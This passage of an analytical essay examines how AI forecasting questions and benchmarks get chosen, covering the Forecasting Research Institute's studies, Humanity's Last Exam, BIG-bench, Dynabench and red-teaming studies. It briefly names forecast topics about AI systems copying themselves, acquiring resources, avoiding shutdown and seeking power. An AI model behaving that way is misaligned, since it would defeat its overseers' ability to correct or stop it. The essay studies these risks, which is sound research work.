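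Still, the method greatly extends what organisers can ask. Karger and colleagues would use it to judge which policies reduce a risk, which explanations are convincing, and even which questions are worth asking. Organisers can now consider it for questions they would otherwise leave out because no fact will ever settle them, though it is largely unproven for the long run.

### Asking experts what would change their minds

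*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) tested another way to find relevant questions. Staff at the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. They began by asking for the probability that AI would cause human extinction, defined as the population falling below 5,000, by 2100.

They then asked for an event that had at least a 10% chance of happening by a nearer date, usually 2030, and would change this probability a lot. The interviewee picked the best candidate, estimated the risk of extinction if it happened, and did the same for two later dates, usually 2050 and 2070. The result is a conditional tree, in which each event is a fork and the risk of extinction depends on the path taken. A team of writers used the interviews to produce 75 forecasting questions.

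Eight superforecasters spent about a minute rating each question, then about 20 minutes on each question in a shortlist. Eleven experts who were worried about AI also rated parts of the shortlist. The superforecasters were relatively sceptical and had already spent a long time arguing with worried experts in a separate project.

### Measuring how informative a question is

McCaslin and colleagues score a question by its value of information, which is how much a forecaster expects the answer to change their belief about the final question. Call the final question *U*, and the nearer event *c*. The score, as a share of the highest possible, is

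[*P*(*c*) · *D*(*c*) + *P*(not *c*) · *D*(not *c*)] / *H*(*U*)

*H*(*U*) is the entropy of the final question, a measure of how uncertain the forecaster is to begin with. If *p* is the original probability of *U*, then

*H* = −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*)

*D* is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far an answer moves the forecaster's belief. If the probability of *U* changes from *p* to *q*, then

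*D* = *q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln[(1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)]

Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of extinction at 2%, gives another event a 10% chance, and would raise the extinction risk to 10% if that event happened. The risks with and without the event, weighted by their probabilities, must average 2%, so the risk if it doesn't happen is (0.02 − 0.1 × 0.1) / 0.9, or about 1.11%.

The divergence is 0.0843 if the event happens and 0.0024 if it doesn't. Weighted by their chances of 10% and 90%, these give an expected divergence of 0.0106. Dividing that by the entropy, 0.0980, gives 10.8%, the share of the uncertainty about extinction that the forecaster expects the answer to remove.

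The table compares that event with two others, for a forecaster who starts at 2%:

| Chance of the event | Extinction risk if it happens | Extinction risk if it doesn't | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1.1% | 10.8% |
| 1% | 10% | 1.9% | 0.9% |
| 50% | 3% | 1% | 2.7% |

The formula fixes the problem with the Tokyo example, since a question about an alarming event scores badly if the event almost certainly won't happen. It also works for one person at a time, so a question can score well even if raters disagree.

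### How the experts' questions compared

Among questions due to resolve around 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on Metaculus and Manifold (p = .025). Among questions with later dates, they were eleven times as informative, but the evidence for a difference was weaker (p = .10).

These are large multiples of very small numbers. The average interview question for 2030 would remove about 1.2% of a superforecaster's uncertainty about extinction, and the average popular question roughly 0.1%. The trade-off between rigour and relevance is clearer in the worried experts' ratings. These experts expected the answer to a 2030 question to remove 0.6% of their uncertainty on average, compared with 5.9% for questions about 2050 and 2070, whose answers are decades away.

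With only eight raters, one person can also change the result. The top question for 2030 was whether AI systems would shut large numbers of people out of voting, banking, travel, the internet, housing or jobs. One rater gave this a 0.5% chance but said it would raise the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10%, which works out to 25% of the maximum. Without that answer, the question's average would drop from 3.6% to about 0.5%, and the ninefold gap would shrink to roughly sixfold. McCaslin and colleagues kept such answers because an outlier among eight people may represent a real faction in a larger group.

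The ratings for 2030 were also unstable. The same people's one-minute and 20-minute scores were almost uncorrelated (0.03). In the quick round, they all gave zero to a question about whether revenue from deep learning would keep doubling every two years. The question reached the shortlist only because people standing in for the worried experts liked it, and it then ranked second among the 2030 questions. Of the 75 questions, 62 never got the longer rating, so the quick round may well have eliminated some good ones.

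The comparison with platforms is a little unfair because McCaslin and colleagues picked the platform questions by popularity. Two of them, whether AI could make a full-length film on request and whether a language model could beat a top chess player, scored zero. People presumably forecast these because they are fun. The platforms also had more relevant questions, such as whether an AI malfunction would kill at least 100 people or cause a billion dollars of damage before 2032, but this one wasn't among those rated.

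The ninefold figure also comes entirely from the sceptical superforecasters. The worried experts rated only two platform questions. One asked whether a machine would match graduate students in a broad test of intelligence before 2040. The experts rated it 4.2%, higher than most of the interview questions they saw, while the superforecasters rated it 0.14%. Anyone choosing the most informative questions therefore has to decide whose beliefs the questions should inform.

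There was a difference in subject matter too:

| Subject | Interview questions | Platform questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI capabilities and investment | 36% | 48% |
| Social, political and economic effects | 24% | 33% |
| Alignment | 20% | 12% |
| Harms from AI | 20% | 7% |

A question could have several labels, and the figures are shares of all the labels. When questions are counted instead, a third of the interview set concerned harms from AI, compared with a tenth of the platform set.

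This partly reflects who took part, since people who expect a disaster will suggest more questions about disasters. McCaslin and colleagues found their experts through their own and their funders' contacts, and 13 of the 21 put the risk of extinction above 10%. The median expert in the 2022 tournament had put it at 3%.

Gatekeeping doesn't seem to explain why platforms have so few such questions. Since August 2024, Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) has included the extinction question and four of the most informative interview questions, and Manifold has them as well. The platforms accepted the questions once someone had written them. But writing them took two dozen interviews and a team of specialists, and McCaslin and colleagues call the large amount of labour a primary limitation of the method. An ordinary user with the same worry might have given up, or proposed something too vague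 to accept.

### What the wording leaves out

Turning a worry into a checkable question can change what forecasters are predicting. One expert's warning sign was the development of "advanced, planning, strategically-aware AI", as defined by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Roughly, this is a very capable system that makes plans and understands what it could gain from power over people. No existing test can establish whether such a system exists, so the question became whether, by 2030, Carlsmith will say he is at least 90% confident that one does. If he can't answer, a panel chosen by researchers from Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study, will answer instead.

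That question is easy to settle, but the answer depends partly on Carlsmith. A company might keep a strategically aware system secret from him, or he might be cautious and rarely give probabilities above 80%. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the system will exist, and a 50% chance that he'd be confident enough if it did. The right forecast is then 20%. Anyone who read that as the chance of strategically aware AI would think it half as likely as it is.

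The question about AI shutting people out of voting or banking began with an expert's scenario in which AI took away people's control over an important part of their lives and the response was inadequate. The final version sets thresholds, such as AI keeping 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election, but doesn't mention the response. The answer could still be "yes" if a government discovered the fault the next day and held the election again. Keeping 4% of citizens from voting for ten years wouldn't meet the election threshold.

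The writers also had instructions to adjust thresholds or drop conditions if an event seemed too likely or too unlikely. These changes make a question more informative on average, but it may no longer closely match what the expert feared.

Some worries about slow social change could be turned into checkable questions. One expert imagined a world in which people mostly communicate with AI. The writers produced several tests for 2070, including whether more than half of American adults will say that, outside work, they spend more time communicating with AI than with humans. This comes fairly close to the worry about people relying on chatbots, but it measures time and can't show whether anyone has stopped thinking for themselves.

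They never finished another question, about whether friendships, trust in institutions and democracy would decline while people turned to romantic chatbots. A lack of data can't fully explain this, because they used a Gallup survey on whether people have friends they can count on, along with figures on trust and democracy, for a different question. They ran out of time for some of the other questions, and may have for this one too.

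### How the final question decides the rest

Whether a question counts as informative depends on the final question, which the researchers chose. One of the lowest-rated questions was whether charitable giving in the United States would collapse, corruption would rise sharply in the US or Europe, or autocracy would spread around the world by 2050. It scored about 0.25% with both superforecasters and experts. The low score means they didn't see these changes as a likely sign of extinction, though they may still have thought the decline of democracy was important.

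If the final question had been whether most people will live in democracies in 2100, the same question would probably have ranked near the top. A question about discrimination by hiring software would score close to zero in the extinction study, however common such discrimination was. A formula can therefore make an agenda look neutral, although the most important choice, which final question to use, is made before any calculation.

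McCaslin and colleagues were open about their choice and suggested trying the method on nuclear policy and climate change. They published their interview guide and a calculator for the scores. An organisation of content moderators could use these to find the best early signs of worsening conditions in their industry, if it could pay for the interviews and raters.

The 10% floor was meant to stop interviewees from naming spectacular events that will almost certainly never happen, but it would also have excluded the questions that some raters found most informative, if those raters had been the ones suggesting events. The superforecasters' highest-rated question overall was whether AI would kill more than a million people by 2050 without an effective response, and they gave it only a 6% chance on average. The rater who was so alarmed by AI shutting people out of voting and banking gave that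 event a 0.5% chance. McCaslin and colleagues mention an argument for raising the floor, since experts sometimes think a danger in their field is likelier than superforecasters do, but that would exclude even more of these events.

### The monthly expert panel

In June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute began a larger project. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) covers the first three monthly surveys, which 339 experts answered along with superforecasters and members of the public. Each survey has five or six questions. The institute writes the questions itself, using ideas from research papers, policy reports, forecasting platforms, well-known people in AI, its own earlier studies, academic advisers and the panel members. The questions are about what goes into AI (such as money and electricity), what AI can do, how widely people use it, its effects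 on society, and broad scenarios for the future.

The institute prefers to settle questions with published data or new research. If neither is available, it will ask the panel for its best estimate when the date arrives. This lets the institute ask about things that nobody measures, provided that experts can make a reasonable estimate later. A third option is to score forecasters against one another, as in reciprocal scoring, but the first three surveys didn't use it.

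The panel has asked about at least one slow social change that company tests tend to miss. The median expert expects 15% of American adults to use AI daily for companionship or emotional support by 2030, up from 6%, and 30% by 2040. Like the question about time spent talking to AI, this question measures how common the behaviour is, not whether it harms people.

Questions can also come from panel members' earlier answers. The first survey asked them to describe AI's main cognitive limitations. The second listed their answers and asked what percentage of the panel would consider each limitation serious at the end of 2030. This gives experts some control over what is asked, but it also turns a question about AI into one about the panel's opinions.

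A similar change caused confusion in the first survey. The survey described slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI, and asked what share of the panel would choose each as the best match at the end of 2030. The institute then reported the average answer for rapid progress as a 23% chance of rapid progress. The pseudonymous writer titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, pointed out that the two are different. An expert who is certain that progress will be rapid but expects only 60% of colleagues to agree should answer 60%, and so should an expert who thinks there is a 60% chance of rapid progress and expects everybody to recognise it.

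The institute corrected its wording, defended using questions it can score, and said its main findings stood. titotal suggested also asking directly for the probability of each scenario. That seems right, and it would take little extra effort. A forecast that nobody can score is still useful for learning what experts believe, even if it can't show which of them to trust.

Later surveys reflect both importance and convenience. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, staff say they designed the fourth survey around the possibility that AI will speed up AI research, a risk for which Prandi and colleagues had found no benchmark questions. The fifth asked when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's own benchmark. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, Good Judgment complains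 that the institute's summary made the answers sound more bullish than they were. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the matter, as does the institute. A question about ForecastBench is also convenient for the institute because it can always settle the answer itself.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes the panel's eighth survey, which asked about AI's overall impact on society and, for the first time, repeated a question from the first survey. The panel is not mainly about danger, and its team explained in replies to readers of *Introducing LEAP* that most questions about risk go to separate projects, with some to follow in later surveys. Anyone who judged experts' concerns only by the panel's subjects would probably underestimate how much they worry about catastrophes.

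### What has come true so far

By the middle of 2025, 38 short-run questions from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament had resolved. Experts and superforecasters did about equally well, and both underestimated AI progress, so the results can't settle which group to believe about extinction. More answers are due in 2030, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* says they will help show how short-run accuracy relates to accuracy over a longer period. The top-rated questions from the conditional trees study won't begin to resolve until 2030 either, so nobody can check before then whether the raters will change their minds as much as they predicted.

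Questions about a single year get answers sooner, but question writers often have to use someone else's measure. The blog Planned Obsolescence describes a December 2024 survey about what would happen in AI by the end of 2025. The survey had five questions about benchmarks, four about the risk categories in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, one about revenue and one about public attention. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast was right or fairly close on four of the five benchmarks. On the fifth, a hacking test called Cybench, forecasters underestimated progress by 20 percentage points.

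The questions about OpenAI's risk categories depended on OpenAI continuing to rate its models in the same way. In April 2025, while the forecasts were still open, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, one of those categories. There is no sign that OpenAI was thinking about forecasters, but its decision means that anyone who now wants to ask how dangerous it considers its models' powers of persuasion will struggle to find a checkable answer.

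## What happens when anyone may submit a question

Letting anyone submit questions is an obvious remedy for any blind spots among the people who write AI tests and forecasting questions. It reliably produces more questions, but whether it brings in new topics depends on what form the questions must take and who selects them. The best-documented case is Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a crowdsourced benchmark of graduate-level questions.

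### The call for Humanity's Last Exam

In September 2024, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit that works on large-scale AI risks, announced the exam with Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers. Scale AI's *Submit Your Toughest Questions for Humanity's Last Exam* (2024) gave people until November 1 to send in questions from any field. The best 50 questions would earn $5,000 each and the next 500 would earn $500 each. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the resulting paper, and people with more accepted questions would appear higher in the author list.

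Question writers didn't need a formal qualification, but Scale AI strongly encouraged them to be PhD students or above, or to have at least five years' experience in a technical job. Its rule of thumb was that a question was probably too easy if a randomly chosen undergraduate could understand it. The organisers banned questions about virology and about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber weapons.

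Nearly 1,000 people from more than 500 institutions in 50 countries contributed, according to the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026), in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. Most were professors, researchers or people with graduate degrees. Only a small share of what they tried ended up in the exam:

| Stage | Number | What reduced it |
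|---|---|---|
| Attempts on the submission site | More than 70,000 | |
| Questions sent to reviewers | About 13,000 | Leading AI models had to fail them |
| Candidates after review | About 6,000 | Reviewers with graduate degrees in the field |
| Public exam | 2,500 | Approval by organisers or trained reviewers, then later checks |

The organisers also kept some questions private, to catch developers whose models had memorised the public ones. The first public version had 3,000 questions. Scale AI then offered rewards for spotting errors, removed questions that a web search could answer, and settled on 2,500 questions in April 2025.

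The call brought in subjects few AI researchers would have thought of. One question is to translate the Palmyrene script on a Roman tombstone, and another is how many pairs of tendons a particular hummingbird bone supports. But mathematics makes up 41% of the exam, compared with 9% for the humanities and social sciences together. The HLE consortium says it emphasised mathematics to test deep reasoning. Mathematicians may also have submitted more questions, or theirs may have passed the filters more easily, since a proof usually leaves less room for argument than a reading of a poem. We can't distinguish these explanations using only the shares in the final exam.

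### What the filters select for

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) first tested each submitted question on several leading models. A question with an exact answer passed if the models got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question passed if they did worse on average than random guessing. The answer also had to be short, indisputable and easy for a computer to check. The instructions to reviewers restricted the exam to English and excluded open-ended questions and questions about morality.

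Someone worried that voters are handing their judgement over to chatbots could not have turned that worry into an HLE question, because it concerns what happens to a person over months and an exam can only test a model's answers. Nor could a content moderator have used the exam to get developers to report what they pay. As far as anyone knows, nobody at HLE refused such questions, because the form of the call made them pointless to send. These are non-decisions, though rather innocent ones, since any academic exam has to limit its subject.

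HLE's format is enough to explain why Prandi and colleagues found no questions about self-replication or evading human oversight. Indifference to AI risk is a poor explanation, since the Center for AI Safety exists to reduce such risks. The ban on weapons questions is also easy to defend. Still, the organisers chose the format, the models that questions had to stump, the reviewers and the winners, so they kept most of the control over what was asked even though anyone could submit a question.

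Selecting for difficulty tends to exclude questions that models only occasionally get wrong. Suppose a model gives dangerous medical advice in one conversation out of 100. A question that exposes this fault would usually get a good answer when its author tried it on the site, so the filter would exclude it. A rare failure on an easy question can matter more than a consistent failure on a question about hummingbird anatomy, because far more people will ask the easy one.

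*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind benchmark, uses nearly the opposite filter. It includes simple, relatable prompts that people would be surprised to see a leading model get wrong, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The five best models got 96% to 98% of the 544 prompts right on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently over repeated tries and closely related versions of a prompt.

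HLE could not have revealed this weakness, however many people had contributed. Google is now inviting outsiders to work on the problem too. *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* (Kelly, 2026) announces a contest on Google's data-science site alongside the exam. But its three criteria don't select for harm either, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception.

### Wrong answers and rising scores

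A filter that keeps the questions models fail can raise the share of questions with wrong answer keys, because a model that answers such a question correctly is marked wrong. If 4% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong key and the models failed nearly all of these, about 2,800 of the 13,000 questions that reached reviewers would be bad, or more than a fifth. This example only illustrates the effect, since the real numbers are unknown and many attempts were probably repeated tries at the same question.

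Expert review did not fully correct for this. FutureHouse, a research group that builds AI agents for science, found that roughly 30% of the chemistry and biology answers were wrong or unsupportable. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check the answer fully. Phan and colleagues report that experts in the organisers' own audits disagreed with a smaller share of the answers, 15.4% in one audit and about 18% in another. They have since announced HLE-Rolling, a version they can keep correcting.

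The most thorough repair came from Alibaba, the Chinese technology company that develops the Qwen models. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) accepted 668 of the 2,500 questions unchanged, corrected and approved another 1,143, and marked the remaining 689 as uncertain. Correcting the errors raised models' scores by about 7 to 12 points but hardly changed the order of the seven models in the main results. The only change was that two models that had tied for fourth place, one of them Alibaba's, moved slightly apart.

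The repairs also affected the exam's mix of subjects. Zhai and colleagues corrected questions only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where experts could settle the answer objectively. Flawed questions in other subjects, such as history or engineering, were usually classed as uncertain instead. The 1,811 approved questions therefore probably include an even smaller share of humanities questions than the full exam. The repair team dropped some of the questions that least met the call's requirement for checkable answers.

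Models' scores on the exam have risen sharply. GPT-4o scored 2.7% on the original and o1 scored 8.0%, while GPT-5 reached 25.3% in 2025 and Gemini 3 Pro about 40% on the text-only questions in early 2026. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that compares AI models, replaced HLE in its main index with HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions from the same organisers. Claude Opus 5.5 led on the new set with 68%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 64%.

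The progress is real, but the scores aren't strictly comparable because the sets of questions differ, and the starting point was low partly because the organisers had removed questions that early models could answer. The HLE consortium says that a high score would show expert-level performance on closed academic questions, but would not by itself show that a model can do research on its own. A high score also wouldn't show that the model is safe, because the exam wasn't designed to test safety.

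### Three looser invitations

BIG-bench, a benchmark from 2022, had a looser format. Google researchers invited anyone to propose a task on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and offered co-authorship but no prize money. The paper, *Beyond the Imitation Game*, lists 204 tasks by 450 authors from 132 institutions. Contributors could submit ordinary lists of questions or a small program that exchanged several messages with a model. They sent in tasks on Swahili proverbs, chess and guessing films from emoji, and several on social bias, a subject HLE's rules would mostly have excluded.

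Most of the variety that the open call produced disappeared when other researchers picked out a harder set. BIG-Bench Hard, one of the six collections that Prandi and colleagues counted, kept 23 tasks on which earlier models had not beaten the average human rater. It also required multiple-choice or exact answers, which are easy to score, and it left out the tasks on social bias. The researchers wanted to study reasoning and had no apparent reason to suppress anything. But many developers then reported results on the 23 tasks, and far fewer people looked at the rest.

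In *Your favourite, most neglected questions?*, Metaculus asked its users to suggest questions for a contest of about a dozen questions, which it was planning with researchers who study the psychology of forecasting. Each question had to have a yes-or-no answer, resolve in roughly two to five months, interest some of the other participants and not depend on context that the others were unlikely to know. These conditions are sensible for an experiment, but the last one works against the aim of finding neglected questions, because people usually know little about a neglected topic. The time limit also rules out questions about any harm that takes a year to appear.

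Most people who saw this invitation already used Metaculus. They could suggest topics the site's staff had overlooked, but topics its whole community overlooks would probably have stayed missing. With only a dozen places, the staff and researchers also had to reject most suggestions, whatever their quality.

Weval, a project of the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), doesn't require questions to have short answers. CIP describes it as an open platform for building evaluations of "what matters to you" and compares it to Wikipedia. People can build evaluations on subjects from medical chatbots to legal assistance, and can grade the quality of an answer instead of only whether it matches a key. Weval's introduction for programmers says that current evaluations "measure what's easy, not what's important." Karger and colleagues made a similar complaint about forecasting tournaments.

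The same introduction describes the intended users as developers, AI researchers and experts in particular fields. This group is wider than PhD students in mathematics, and a nurse or a tenants' lawyer could reasonably feel included, but it is narrower than everyone affected by AI. To find out whether Weval has changed which topics people test, somebody would have to count its evaluations by subject and author, then check whether any developer acted on them. As on Manifold, people can submit questions to Weval without approval, but nobody has to take notice of the results.

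### Questions written by machines

AI systems could fill gaps that human volunteers leave, because they don't need free time, a degree or a prize to write a question. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that the company FutureSearch built to write forecasting questions. The system starts from a piece of text, such as a news article. An AI agent researches the subject on the web and proposes up to seven rough questions, and another agent gives each one precise resolution criteria. Further agents then rate the questions, and the system keeps only those that get the top rating for quality, for clarity and for whether an AI agent could find the answer.

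In autumn 2025, the system generated 14,073 questions from 2,500 seeds and kept 1,499, or about 11%. An expert later worked out the answers to a random sample of 100 and found that three had to be annulled, one because a US government shutdown had stopped data collection. From this, Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 96% of the questions were verifiable and unambiguous.

They compare this with Metaculus, which has historically annulled about 8% of its questions. The margin of error on their own rate runs from 1.1% to 8.4%, so the machine's advantage is not certain. Its task was also easier, because all its questions were due to resolve within eleven weeks. The data source for a Metaculus question about 2040 has far more time to disappear. Even so, machines can now clearly do much of the drafting that McCaslin and colleagues found laborious.

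The largest topic groups were regulation and policy (22.5%), US government (12.6%), and economics and markets (11.7%). AI had no group of its own, unlike sport, hurricanes and commercial space launches, though the other groups may include individual questions about AI. Bosse and colleagues acknowledge that the system emphasises current affairs over science and technology.

This follows from the 2,500 seeds, of which 2,000 were recent news articles and 500 were forecasts of the revenue of large American companies. The system was very unlikely to produce a question about a harm that no newspaper had reported and that didn't affect a big company's revenue. Such harms were left out because they were missing from the text it started with, not because it had rated them unimportant.

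The filters added a second bias. AI agents struggled to find answers in databases that require filling in a form, and to confirm that an obscure event had not happened. A question about working conditions at a contractor in Kenya could run into both problems. Requiring an AI-checkable answer therefore favours events that institutions announce and the press covers. This is a reasonable choice for FutureSearch, which wanted questions for testing AI forecasters. It treated relevance to decisions as a secondary aim because that depends on who is deciding.

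The design could help people who are left out, because any text can serve as a seed. A union of content moderators could feed in its own reports and quickly get a batch of precise questions. It would no longer need a team of specialists to write the resolution criteria, though it would still need to get the questions onto a platform and persuade forecasters to answer them. Bosse and colleagues suggest applying the system to biosecurity and AI development next, which would be easy, but somebody would still be choosing the topic.

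### Who answers an open call

Schattschneider objected to pluralists like Dahl, who expected people with a grievance to make themselves heard. He wrote that in the pluralist heaven "the heavenly chorus sings with a strong upper-class accent", because the people who join pressure groups are mostly those who already have money and education. Similarly, an open call for questions may mainly attract people with spare time, technical skill and good English. An open call could even make matters worse, since organisers can then say everyone had a chance to speak.

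HLE seems to fit this description. Its contributors had less than seven weeks between the announcement and the deadline, had to write in English, and were mostly academics. Some specialities also got extra questions from a single enthusiast. One contributor writes on a personal page, also called *Humanity's Last Exam*, that the organisers accepted 14 of their questions, many of them about computational game theory. The average was about 2.5 accepted questions per contributor.

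But this is weaker evidence for Schattschneider's point than it looks. The organisers had asked for people with advanced training, so the result mostly reflects that request. Wikipedia is a better test of who volunteers when nobody discourages them, because anyone can edit it. Surveys have repeatedly found that a large majority of its editors are men.

The best evidence on the other side is that well-placed people sometimes raise other people's problems. BIG-bench's authors were largely researchers at universities and companies, and they still contributed tests of social bias. Dahl would have expected this. HLE's contributors from 50 countries might have spoken for many groups too, if the exam had had room for what they wanted to say. (The figure doesn't show how many came from each country, so it may overstate the exam's diversity.)

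For benchmarks, the format therefore looks like a bigger obstacle than the contributors' background. If a wider range of people had answered HLE's call, they would probably have submitted a wider range of questions, but still hard academic ones. Contributors' background matters more when the format is looser, because a researcher can describe discrimination in general terms but may not know which question a rejected job applicant would ask.

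### Paying, reserving places and explaining refusals

Paying people could make it easier for those without spare time to take part. HLE's prizes did this poorly because there were only 550 for the roughly 13,000 questions that reached reviewers. The prize money averaged about $38 per question at that stage, and most questions won nothing. A salaried professor can accept those odds, but a contractor who loses an hour's wages to write a question may not. A fixed fee for every serious submission would be fairer, but it would also attract large numbers of careless or machine-written questions, giving reviewers even more to turn away.

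Topic quotas directly change which questions are selected. For example, organisers could reserve 200 places for questions about effects on workers, and would then have to find a format that works for such questions. Someone would still have to choose the categories, but that choice would be public and open to challenge.

HLE-Diamond has something like a quota, since half its questions test reasoning and half test knowledge. Artificial Analysis found that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 78% on reasoning, while Claude scored 58% on knowledge and Astra 50%. If reasoning had made up 80% of the set, Claude's overall lead would have shrunk from 4 points to 1.6. This example doesn't show that quotas bring in neglected risks, because the organisers balanced two kinds of academic question.

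The third design is to publish the reasons for rejection. HLE's reviewers gave feedback on some questions, but not everyone learned why theirs had failed. In *sweenesm's Shortform*, sweenesm describes writing a question about a field whose literature had contained false ideas, since corrected, and not knowing why it wasn't accepted. BIG-bench did better, since its reviewers discussed submissions openly on GitHub. Published reasons would do little for people who never hear of the call for submissions. But they would help outsiders see whether a topic is missing because nobody submitted it or because the organisers kept refusing it, a distinction that arguments about agenda power tend to lack.

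None of these projects ran its call for questions in two ways and compared the results. HLE offered everyone the same prizes, so we can't tell from it who would have stayed away without them. Organisers could easily run a proper test by offering a fixed fee to a random half of the nurses, moderators and teachers they invite, and only the chance of a prize to the other half, then comparing how many reply and what they ask about.

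In the meantime, HLE's organisers could publish the number of questions from each academic subject and institution at every stage, from those that reached reviewers to the final 2,500. Contributors had to give both details with each submission. Anyone could then see whether humanities questions were scarce from the start or became scarce at a later stage.

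## What happens when critics and outsiders write the questions

An open call gets questions from whoever answers it. Organisers who want different questions can look for people who disagree with them, or who know places and professions that AI developers don't. Researchers use "adversarial" for several different arrangements of this kind. In some, people try to make a model fail at a task that somebody else has set. In others, opponents in a debate about risk work out together which questions would change their minds. Some projects also ask people from outside the developers' setting to name harms the developers may have missed.

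### Trying to make a model fail

In 2021, Douwe Kiela and colleagues, many of them at Facebook, described Dynabench, a website where people tried to write examples that an AI model would get wrong and another person would get right. The first four tasks were answering questions about a text, judging whether one sentence follows from another, recognising positive and negative opinions, and detecting hate speech. Once researchers had trained a better model, a new round could start against it. Kiela and colleagues hoped this would stop benchmarks from becoming too easy soon after publication.

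The method is good at finding weak spots within a task. For hate speech, trained annotators wrote about 40,000 examples over four rounds. But a contributor who worried that people were coming to depend on chatbots could not raise that concern there, because the site only tested whether a model handled a piece of text correctly.

Other researchers soon found limits even within the tasks. Divyansh Kaushik and colleagues reported in 2021 that question-answering models trained on such examples did better on other adversarial tests, but usually worse on a wide range of ordinary ones. The AI researchers Samuel Bowman and George Dahl warned that collecting only examples that one model gets wrong can leave out skills the task needs but the model already has. Humanity's Last Exam's filter later had a similar problem. MLCommons, an industry consortium, took over Dynabench in 2022, and a 2023 contest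 called Adversarial Nibbler applied the idea to the safety of image generators.

Safety testers use a related method called red teaming, in which people deliberately try to get harmful output from a model. *STAR*, a Google DeepMind study (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), sorted the conversations from three exercises by topic and found no sign that testers with open instructions covered a wider range of topics than testers with detailed ones. Testers at the hacking conference DEF CON, who had fairly open instructions, often targeted passwords and personal data. Testers in an earlier Anthropic exercise concentrated on crime and other malicious uses.

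The researchers also sorted conversations that ordinary users had flagged because a company's AI system behaved badly. About 30% of these were about advice and recommendations, compared with less than 1% of the testers' conversations. Users may flag advice because it is useless rather than harmful, and the sorting could reflect differences in style as well as topic. Still, users complained about a subject that the testers had barely covered in more than 11,000 hostile conversations.

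### Questions that would change an opponent's mind

People who disagree about a risk can try to agree on what evidence would bring their views closer together, which psychologists call an adversarial collaboration. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute organised one between 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the groups had eight weeks to read, argue online and talk in pairs by video. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

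Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. They then looked for questions that would change those estimates, usually ones that would be answered by 2030. Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas. Every two weeks the staff turned about 11 of the most promising into forecasting questions, 33 in total. Participants spent around ten minutes on each question, though four got about an hour.

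The researchers ranked the questions by value of information, the measure they also used for the experts' conditional trees. These came top among the questions due by 2030:

| Most informative for the sceptics | Most informative for the worried group |
|---|---|
| Will the median superforecaster put the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more? | Will three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk? |
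| Will top superforecasters be at least 90% sure that a technology able to cause human extinction will exist by 2100? | Will two major powers be in a declared war for at least a year? |
| Will an AI heavily influence a democratic election on its own initiative? | Will METR or a similar group find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down? |
| Will a developer try to disable a costly AI system after it seeks power? | The METR question again, in slightly different words |
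| Will there be an international AI safety body that includes the US and China? | Will experts accept a theoretical solution to the alignment problem? |

No question is on both lists. If either group had written the questions alone, it would have left out most of what the other wanted to know, probably without meaning to. Each group's top question is whether people like themselves will change their minds. Such a question may predict a forecaster's beliefs well, but someone else still has to work out what real-world evidence would justify the change.

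Some familiar subjects were useless for this purpose. The median participant in each group would not change their estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe at all if the US government required developers to test AI systems before deployment, or if the American economy grew by 4% a year until 2030. A legislator might still want forecasts on both subjects for other reasons.

### How little the two sides converged

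Over the eight weeks, the sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six worried participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs, but three of the six cited events outside the project. GPT-4 had just come out, and they thought politicians and the public were taking the risk more seriously than expected.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary thought the result counted against the worried side, and suggested that an argument is probably too weak to trust if it can't persuade smart people with good forecasting records. This is a fair point about long chains of reasoning, but a good record on elections and wars may not carry over to AI. Both the superforecasters and the experts in the institute's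 2022 tournament had underestimated AI progress.

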